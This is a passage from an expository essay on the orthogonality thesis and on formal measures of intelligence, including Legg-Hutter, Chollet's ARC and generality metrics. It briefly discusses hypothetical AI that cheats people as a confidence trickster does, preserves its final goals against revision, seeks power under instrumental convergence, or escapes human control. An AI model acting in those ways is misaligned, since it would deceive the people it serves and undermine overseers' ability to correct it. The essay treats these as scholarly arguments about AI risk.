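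He takes the practical lesson to be that designers can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often go further and treat a claim about which minds are possible as though it showed which are likely. The objection is fair, because the orthogonality thesis would still be true if engineers made a thousand highly intelligent machines and 999 of them were kind. Anyone who argues that hostile AI is probable needs separate evidence about how engineers will produce AIs.

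### Levels of intelligence or profiles of ability

Bostrom's phrase "level of intelligence" seems to assume that intelligence is a single scale. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that either intelligence or goals lie along a single dimension. If they don't, it is misleading to picture intelligence and goals as two axes, but one can still say that nearly every pairing of an ability profile with a final goal describes a possible mind. This doesn't require ranking the profiles, just as one can say that any make of car could be any colour without ranking makes or colours.

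Armstrong's definitions compare minds task by task, much as dominance does. He calls an AI human-level if it can do every task at least as well as an average person, and superhuman if it outdoes the best human at all or almost all tasks. The second definition falls slightly short of dominance because it allows a few exceptions. His thesis therefore makes sense for very capable AIs even if most pairs of minds can't be ranked.

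Replacing levels with profiles makes it clear that some goals depend on particular abilities. A mind that can't represent other minds can't want them to be happy, however well it plays chess or proves theorems. Bostrom's exception for simple systems with too little memory is another example. So the revised thesis has to exclude goals that a mind can't represent.

This restricts limited minds more than versatile ones. A mind that understands people very well can have the goal of making them happy, but it could also use that understanding to cheat them, as a confidence trickster does. Adding abilities to a mind therefore tends to widen the range of goals it can have. It would narrow the range only if some ability changed what the mind wanted. The main objections to Bostrom's thesis are about whether the ability to reason about one's own goals does this.

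### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon consider a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think that each premise is true on its most charitable reading, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, which is like a human's but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

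Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People can think about their goals, change them for ethical reasons and act on the new ones. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeded humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be beyond control. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they have no information about anything outside the chessboard, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a system would ever begin to consider the rest of the world. They accept that an instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't think superintelligence would be the cause.

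The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the original argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), concluding that it is still "very much alive and kicking". One defense is that chess programs are harmless because they lack breadth, not because they can't reflect on their goals. A system that could predict and plan across business, politics and computer security might be very hard to control whether or not it questioned what it was doing.

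Reflecting on a goal also requires a standard for judging it. Müller and Cannon say that people often reflect when their goals conflict, and a person who gives up counting sand does so because they care about other things. An agent that wanted only to count sand could consider its goal at length and still judge every alternative by how much sand would go uncounted. It would usually keep that goal, according to Bostrom's argument about goal preservation.

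That reply works best for agents with one clear goal that is separate from the rest of their thinking. Humans aren't like this, and other minds that evolve or learn might not be either. If a mind has many vague and conflicting motives, thinking about them may well change which ones guide it, and the result would depend on the motives it started with. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that general intelligence can include the ability to revise goals, but this doesn't show that different minds would revise them in the same direction.

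### Whether moral facts would move any mind

Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, expect sufficiently intelligent minds to develop similar goals. They think such minds would discover moral facts, as they would mathematical ones, and then act on them.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from agency itself. He argued that any agent needs freedom and some well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them. To be consistent, it must also recognise the same right in every other agent. Armstrong cites the researcher András Kornai, who considers this a promising starting point for AI ethics. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. An agent could want freedom and try to get it without thinking that anyone has a duty to provide it, and it would then have claimed no right that it must extend to others.

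Bostrom argues that even if moral realism is true, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty one needs to grasp moral facts. He compares this agent to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

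A realist may reply that Bostrom protects his thesis by leaving moral understanding out of intelligence. This objection somewhat weakens the case for using the thesis to make predictions about a superintelligence, which by definition exceeds humans in virtually all domains, presumably including moral philosophy. But Bostrom also argues that even if moral beliefs always motivate to some extent, an agent could have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. For example, many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

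*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum essay that argues from moral realism, puts the chance that realism is true at 85%. The essay adds a wager that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. If the wager has a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that realism is false and the wager fails is only 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. But the wager is about whether the outcome would matter, not what an AI would do. Realism alone also wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because moral knowledge would still have to govern the behavior of every mind that has it.

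### Minds without coherent goals

Both of Bostrom's theses are about agents with final goals, but many possible minds may have none, or at least no consistent ones. *Most minds are irrational* (Manheim, 2024) gives the example of someone who would rather have a chocolate bar than two dollars but will also sell the bar for one. They lose a dollar each time they buy and sell, which economists call a money pump.

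Manheim then asks how many sets of preferences contain no cycles like this. With k items there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A mind can prefer either item in each pair, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible sets of preferences. The consistent sets put all the items in a single order, and there are k! of these (k × (k − 1) × … × 1).

| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Consistent sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
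| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million |

Manheim makes a similar estimate for chess. If there are about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns and only one is best, a player choosing among them at random has roughly a one in 10^59 chance of playing perfectly. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this sets the standard too high, because a player can pursue victory fairly well without playing perfectly. Manheim replied that almost all possible chess programs would probably fail a looser standard too. A program that picks legal moves at random beats only some of the worst amateur programs, and not often.

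Manheim acknowledges that these figures have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's trillion bits. Only a tiny share of the minds he counted were consistent because he allowed every possible combination of preferences. If he had defined a mind's preferences as an ordered list, every mind would have been consistent. He adds that the relevant agents are the likely ones rather than all possible ones, and that nobody has a good way to measure how they are distributed.

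Manheim's result casts doubt on the assumption that an unfamiliar mind will have a final goal for an observer to discover. It is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that coherent agents with almost any goal could exist. Competence may make coherence more likely, since an agent that loses a dollar on every trade will soon run out of money and its owners will replace it. But this applies only where inconsistency is harmful. People who would never fall for the chocolate trick can spend years wanting both to lose weight and to eat another slice of cake, and still be good at their jobs.

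## Attempts to define one scale for every possible agent, 1997 to 2021

Bostrom's phrase "level of intelligence" would have an exact meaning if a single score applied to every possible agent. Anyone who defines such a score has to decide which problems count and how much. All agents get the same score if every possible problem counts equally, which is the obvious neutral choice.

### When every problem counts equally

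Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does especially well on one class of problems, worse performance on the others offsets the gain. A search method is any rule for choosing what to try next based on earlier results, such as an oil company's rule for where to drill. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the result more plainly. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods that never try the same option twice do equally well, whatever the measure of performance.

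The smallest example has two drilling sites, a and b, each with oil (1) or without (0). In mathematical terms, the possible oil fields are the four functions from two inputs to the values 0 and 1. One company always drills at a first and another always drills at b first:

| Field | Oil at a | Oil at b | First result, starting at a | First result, starting at b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
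| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the second well, both companies have drilled everywhere and found the same oil. Adding more sites wouldn't help a cleverer company, because a result at one site carries no information about the others. For example, of the two fields with oil at site a, one has oil at site b and the other doesn't.

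In real oil fields, by contrast, oil at one site makes oil nearby more likely. In most of the landscapes in a complete list, the height at each point would be unrelated to the height next to it. A hiker in fog can usually find a hilltop by walking uphill, but not in a landscape of that kind.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie. All the problems must be equally likely, and the collection must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the values of any problem among its sites gives another problem in the collection. With two sites, 7 of the 15 possible collections of fields are closed in this way. With three sites it is 15 of 255, and with four it is 31 of 65,535, or about one in 2,000. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a collection.

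The theorem therefore doesn't rule out general intelligence. An agent can do well on a wide variety of real problems if those problems share regularities, such as causes coming before effects and nearby places being alike. But it has to get its assumptions about these regularities from somewhere, such as evolution or experience. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the result to someone who accepts that some problems are likelier than others but has no idea which. Averaged over every possible assignment of probabilities to problems, all search methods again perform equally well.

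### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Ten years after the theorem, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that avoids the tie by giving simple problems more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

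Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, sometimes with an element of chance.
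- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.

Universal intelligence is a composite score across infinitely many test environments, with a fixed rule for the weights. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. Some such rule is needed because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

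Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also gives the first four numbers but continues with 58, which the writer of an intelligence test would mark wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is more convincing as advice on what to believe than as a reason to give more weight to success in simple environments.

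Two toy environments show what the weights do. Both last ten rounds and have a left and a right button. One, called Left, gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent presses left. The other, called Alternate, gives 0.1 for pressing left in odd rounds and right in even ones. One agent always presses left, and a second alternates, starting with left. Suppose first that the shortest program for Left is 3 bits long and the shortest for Alternate is 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) Then suppose the lengths are swapped.

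| Agent | Reward in Left | Reward in Alternate | Score with 3 and 5 bits | Score with 5 and 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Alternates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

Neither agent dominates, so the one that does better in the environment with the shorter program ranks higher, even if that program is shorter by only one bit.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare some real and imaginary agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to specify and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a simple learner that just keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Armstrong used in his defence of the orthogonality thesis, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They suggest that people might score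 lower than some learning programs, because the human brain is adapted to information from human senses.

A high rank can also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from nothing. Google's driving software would be a better choice, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

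The formula also assumes that the agent tries to maximize reward. An agent built to get as little reward as possible would need as much skill as AIXI, but it would have the lowest score, below an agent that acts at random. Universal intelligence therefore can't serve as the scale that the orthogonality thesis in its original form requires, one that ranks minds by ability regardless of their goals.

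The measure is also hard to use in practice, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a usable test but acknowledged that building one isn't straightforward. A tester can only sample some environments and estimate the rest.

### Choosing the machine chooses the winner

Legg and Hutter knew that the weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. A translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. That increase may be small relative to a long program, but even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

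Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how serious the problem was for his own proposal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call an agent's rule a policy. They call a weighted combination of all the environments, each with a weight above zero, a universal mixture, written ξ. Choosing a reference machine fixes such a mixture. Υ_ξ(π) is a policy's score with those weights, and max Υ_ξ is the highest score any policy can reach with them. Their Corollary 15 is:

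For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, some universal mixture ξ′ gives Υ_ξ′(π) > max Υ_ξ′ − ε.

So any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can be made to score arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. For the idle agent, this requires giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing and gives zero reward forever once it acts.

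Corollary 14 is the reverse. If a policy is the best possible under one mixture, then for every ε > 0 there is another mixture under which it scores at most ε, although the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε. If AIXI's first action is to press left, for example, the proof uses an environment that gives no reward to agents that start with left and the maximum reward to all others. This environment gets 99% of the weight, and all environments share the remaining 1% in their old proportions. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts by pressing right scores at least 0.99.

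Bad weights can also make AIXI itself perform badly, because its starting beliefs are weights of the same kind. Leike and Hutter describe a version that has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. Its starting beliefs make departing from a fixed routine seem so dangerous that it gets only a third of them right, while tossing a coin would get half.

Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't produce a ranking either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents would ever act differently, someone can write an environment that leads both to that point, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Giving that environment nearly all the weight can put either agent ahead, depending on which choice it rewards. Bitterman's rats could dominate his goldfish only because he compared them on a short list of tasks.

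Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that natural choices of machine would rank their simple examples in much the same order. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried by imagining a process that jumps at random from machine to machine, where a shorter translator makes a jump more likely, and looking for the machines where it would spend the most time. He found that the share of time spent on each machine never settles into a stable pattern.

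Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone then has to choose the standard, and even a strict limit might not exclude the troublesome machines. Leike and Hutter calculated that a machine that favours one policy as long as that policy's expected reward stays above a thousandth needs at most ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but its length depends partly on the favoured policy's complexity, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be.

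The natural-machine reply is still plausible for extreme cases, since hardly any language a programmer would choose is likely to rank an idle agent above one that learns. The reply is much less convincing for two capable agents with different strengths, where a few bits could decide which ranks higher.

### Chollet's efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence "against a single absolute scale" and offers a definition that openly depends on human concerns.

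Chollet first separates intelligence from skill, arguing that skill gained from a huge amount of experience is little evidence of intelligence. With unlimited practice data, a program could play a video game well just by storing a huge number of situations with a good move for each, then looking up the nearest match. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

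He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a chosen range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the task required it to generalise. In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average over all the tasks in the range. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by program length, as Legg and Hutter measured simplicity, but he compares each with the length of the shortest adequate solution to the task. Priors are the share of that solution the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information new to the system, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program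 that handles the training examples.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. The first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so on this task the first is twice as intelligent. A program with the answer built in scores almost nothing, since its generalisation difficulty is close to zero.

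Chollet also gives an example in which the simplest explanation fails. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are labelled true, but the next number, −0.1, is also labelled true. A learner that had kept both examples and compared the new number with the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. He thinks preparing for surprises means keeping information that seems useless at the time.

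Before Chollet, Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against dividing by brain size or computing power, but Chollet divides by information instead. Legg and Hutter's score also favours agents that learn quickly, so the two definitions are closer on this point than they look.

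### What stays relative to humans

Every part of Chollet's score depends on a choice of tasks, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He chooses tasks that matter to people. A fair comparison requires that both systems can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. Such a comparison could show that a machine is more intelligent than a person at human tasks, but it could rank a person against an octopus only if the two could learn enough of the same things.

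Chollet takes the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that human intelligence, too, must rest on assumptions that suit some problems and not others. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following the simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can't solve them in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good swimmers, so tests of fitness would produce a general factor, but the fittest person alive couldn't survive on Venus. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis later debated whether such a specialised mind should be called general.

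Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around knowledge that humans seem to have from birth. The test-taker is expected to know that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, and to understand small numbers and basic geometry. Each of the 1,000 puzzles shows about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words, because a person or machine could have learned those in advance. Chollet notes that other primates share much of this inborn knowledge, which makes the test less specific to humans.

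*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests like this may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. Still, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey based that comparison on cost, though, while Chollet's main formula counts only information. A system that is expensive to run could still learn a great deal from three examples.

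### Separating capability from generality

In the last of these proposals, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use two numbers to describe an agent. One measures how far up a scale of difficulty the agent can get, and the other measures how consistently it succeeds below that point. The general factor can't separate these for an individual.

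They start by giving every task a difficulty, h, and plotting the agent's success rate, ψ(h), at each difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. They also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they can compare different tests. For three imaginary agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, the results are:

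| Agent | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves everything above 5 and nothing easier | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three are equally capable, but only the first is easy to predict, because its capability and the difficulty of a task are enough to tell whether it will succeed.

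Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to results from people, other animals and machines. In a maze test, 496 people had an average generality of 0.31, and about 13% of them did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03. Some individuals were very general even though the test showed no strong general factor in the population, with no single factor explaining more than about 12% of the variation in scores.

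Another test used letter puzzles from Hernández-Orallo's earlier work, in which a formula based on program length and running time sets the difficulty. Continuing a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a difficulty of 9, and continuing a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g) has a difficulty of 12. The 48 people averaged 0.45 for generality. Two simple programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard puzzles of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones of other kinds.

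Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality at recognising distorted pictures. Humans and macaques got more than 60% right on all the easiest pictures, which none of the six neural networks did. But in a simple game of learning from rewards, a group of basic learning programs had higher generality than a group of people and about the same capability.

Generality averaged only 0.28 for ten rats that had to pick out a new smell from those they had met before. Having more smells to remember, up to about 70, made surprisingly little difference to their success. This suggests that the task doesn't measure a fixed memory capacity, though some researchers had assumed it did. A generality score can also be low because the difficulty scale is wrong for the animal.

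The orangutans' score of 0.74 on a set of physical tasks doesn't show that they are more general than rats or people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no independent measure of the tasks' difficulty, so they estimated it from the orangutans' own results. If the hard items are defined as those most of the group failed, the group will do better on the easy ones.

Even within one set of results, the relationship between capability and generality can depend on how difficulty is measured. Among 419 programs that sorted irises into species, the more capable ones tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32) when difficulty was based on how many similar flowers belonged to another species. The correlation was 0.11 when difficulty was based on how many questions it takes to identify a flower.

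The choice of formula also affects which agents count as more general. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that people should judge language models by their generality rather than their intelligence, and presents its formula as following the 2021 one. But its formula measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their average difficulty, and treats less scatter as more generality. An agent that could solve only tasks of difficulty 9 to 10 would therefore count as more general than one that solved everything from 0 to 10. The 2021 formula ranks these two agents in the opposite order.

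### What could make one scale special

Anyone can build a scale for all agents by choosing some tasks and weights, so the existence of one is no evidence that intelligence is a single scale. Defending that view requires a reason to prefer one scale to the others. There is no neutral choice, because all agents tie if tasks are weighted equally, and weighting tasks by simplicity depends on the machine used to measure it. We can choose a scale based on human interests, which is why Chollet's definition is useful, but someone with other interests could rank the same minds differently without making a mistake.

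A stronger reason would be that one scale predicts how well many different kinds of mind do on tasks that nobody used to build it. The 2021 work describes a case in which this would happen. If two agents both have perfect generality, the more capable one dominates the other, so such agents would have a natural ranking.

For that to work, the same tasks must be easy for every agent. A person finds it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication. Whichever task is called harder, either the person or the calculator will succeed at it and fail at the easier one.

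## The dispute over superintelligence as a point on a line, from 2017

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He too used the calculator as an example. It is far better than people at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, but neither is smarter than a person. If intelligence were a single scale, he wrote, we could rank a parrot, a horse, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, but nobody has evidence for any such ranking.

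Kelly had four more objections to the forecast that machines will overtake people and then leave them far behind. A mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. A computer can imitate any thought process only if we ignore limits on time and memory, so in practice silicon minds won't think like human ones. Intelligence must have some limit, and people may already be close to it. Thinking alone can't cure cancer, because that also takes experiments. He expected engineers to create many alien kinds of mind, just as they achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones, and he predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better".

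The suggestion that people may be near the limit is the weakest of these. Machines had already passed people at arithmetic and chess, and Kelly gave no reason to think human ability is the limit elsewhere.

Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since found doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length was doubling every four months for the leading models. But METR needed only a collection of tasks that people had timed, not a scale of general intelligence, so one can accept the doubling and still agree with Kelly that intelligence has more than one dimension.

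### Better at everything without a single scale

The main reply to Kelly, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, accepts most of his premises. The post, from the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that all five of his objections could be right and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine only has to outperform us. It compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league center fielder is much better at all of these than the post's author, so nobody has to weight the skills to know who is the better player.

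In other words, the professional dominates the amateur. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, requires something close to dominance and doesn't mention a single scale. The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, but they would rarely matter. Suppose a machine scores 9 and a person scores 5 on each of 99 tasks, but on a hundredth task the machine scores 1 and the person scores 5. The person would have the higher weighted average only if the hundredth task had more weight than the other 99 combined.

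A commenter on the post objected that everyone knows which skills make a good center fielder, but nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. This is true, so any claim of dominance depends on a list of tasks. But people who worry about superintelligence don't need a complete list. A machine that was better than anyone at research, strategy, persuasion and making money could be very dangerous even if it were worse than some animals at other tasks, such as finding acorns.

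The reply doesn't justify the drawings by Yudkowsky and Urban, though. Dominance can show that one mind is ahead of another but not how far ahead, and it can't rank two machines with different strengths. CITP also expects machines to pass people gradually, in one ability after another, so there may be no single moment when AI reaches human level.

### Savant systems

In "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss at length, the philosopher Susan Schneider calls an AI hyperintelligent if it is either a superintelligence or a "savant system". A savant system far exceeds people at some tasks but falls far below them at others. Her main example is chatbots, which have far more knowledge than any one person but have struggled with simple tasks like counting.

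Schneider describes a standard view of AGI as a machine that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Engineers would have to make today's chatbots worse at many things to meet that standard. Someone who expects a humanlike machine before a superhuman one could therefore miss signs that a superhuman one is coming.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and add that this could happen even if the single-scale view were true, because a machine could have the same total as a person but a very different profile of abilities. They have reservations about the word "savant". People have long stereotyped autistic people as savants, though many autistic people have no extraordinary skill and some so-called savants have no recognised condition. They prefer to say that both savants and chatbots have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

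### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the standard for several reasons. They say people keep changing what counts as human-level. For example, people treated chess as a high point of intellect until computers mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider the standard arbitrary. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at human skills such as spelling, so one could just as well measure AI against apes.

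A neutral standard would have to weight every goal and every environment, and they argue that no set of weights is privileged. People can do very little in the deep sea or at the centre of a star. It would be as unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our performance in its environment as for us to leave a language model's computer in a desert without power and call it unintelligent. Still, they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. So the lack of privileged weights still allows many comparisons, and mainly affects those between minds with different strengths.

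Their argument relies partly on Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. This is its weakest part, because the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. But they don't need the claim, because abilities that correlate in people need not correlate in a machine.

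One proposal replaces the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence with a distinction between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test measures only outward familiarity. Familiarity is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. We find dogs more familiar than octopuses, and our neighbours more familiar than people from a distant culture. The proposal's proponents consider AI the strangest intelligence they know of, since it has no body to feed and its makers chose its goals.

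Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this distinction to reinterpret adversarial examples, the subtly altered pictures that fool image-recognition programs but not people. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared these programs to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019. Ilyas's team altered pictures of dogs until a program labelled them as cats, then used these pictures, labelled "cat", to train a new program. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new program did far better than chance at recognising ordinary pictures of cats. The alterations therefore contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, and the program was using information that people can't see.

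Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle no more disproves a machine's intelligence than optical illusions disprove ours. This is a fair warning against judging a mind by one test. But they define general intelligence by the range of environments in which a mind can succeed, and some environments contain people who want to fool it. A program that anyone can mislead with an invisible change is less general in that respect, even if its method is reasonable.

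They also point out that a strange intelligence might lack two other morally important traits that accompany intelligence in humans: sentience, the capacity to feel, and membership in a moral community. If intelligence matters morally for its own sake, such a system could deserve consideration even if it is nothing like us. If intelligence matters only as a sign of sentience, we can't rely on it as a sign in an AI.

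A sympathetic response to Kelly in The New Atlantis raises the related concern that people who accept a single scale of intelligence will treat it as a scale of worth. A century ago, eugenicists argued for sterilising people who scored below a certain level on IQ tests. But there is no logical link between the two scales, as the response acknowledges, so the danger of confusing them isn't evidence against a general factor.

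### LeCun and Hassabis

Kelly had denied that people have general-purpose minds. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said much the same on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only think they are general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. He also said that robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

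Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

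LeCun and three other researchers replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a grid of 25 squares, each black or white, can make about 34 million different pictures, and the number of ways to sort those pictures into two groups has about ten million digits. Nearly all of these ways are arbitrary, so a person would have to memorise all 34 million answers, which nobody could do.

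Nobody would want to learn them, either, so we lose nothing by being unable to. LeCun's standard is too strict for any mind to meet, and Hassabis's is so loose that it hardly distinguishes one mind from another, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, including whatever a brain does when it learns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is more useful than either because it makes generality a matter of degree, so a person is more general than a chess program even though no person can learn everything.

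LeCun also said on the podcast that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies the same. But LeCun's remark doesn't rebut Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument, which is that power would be useful to agents pursuing many different goals.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

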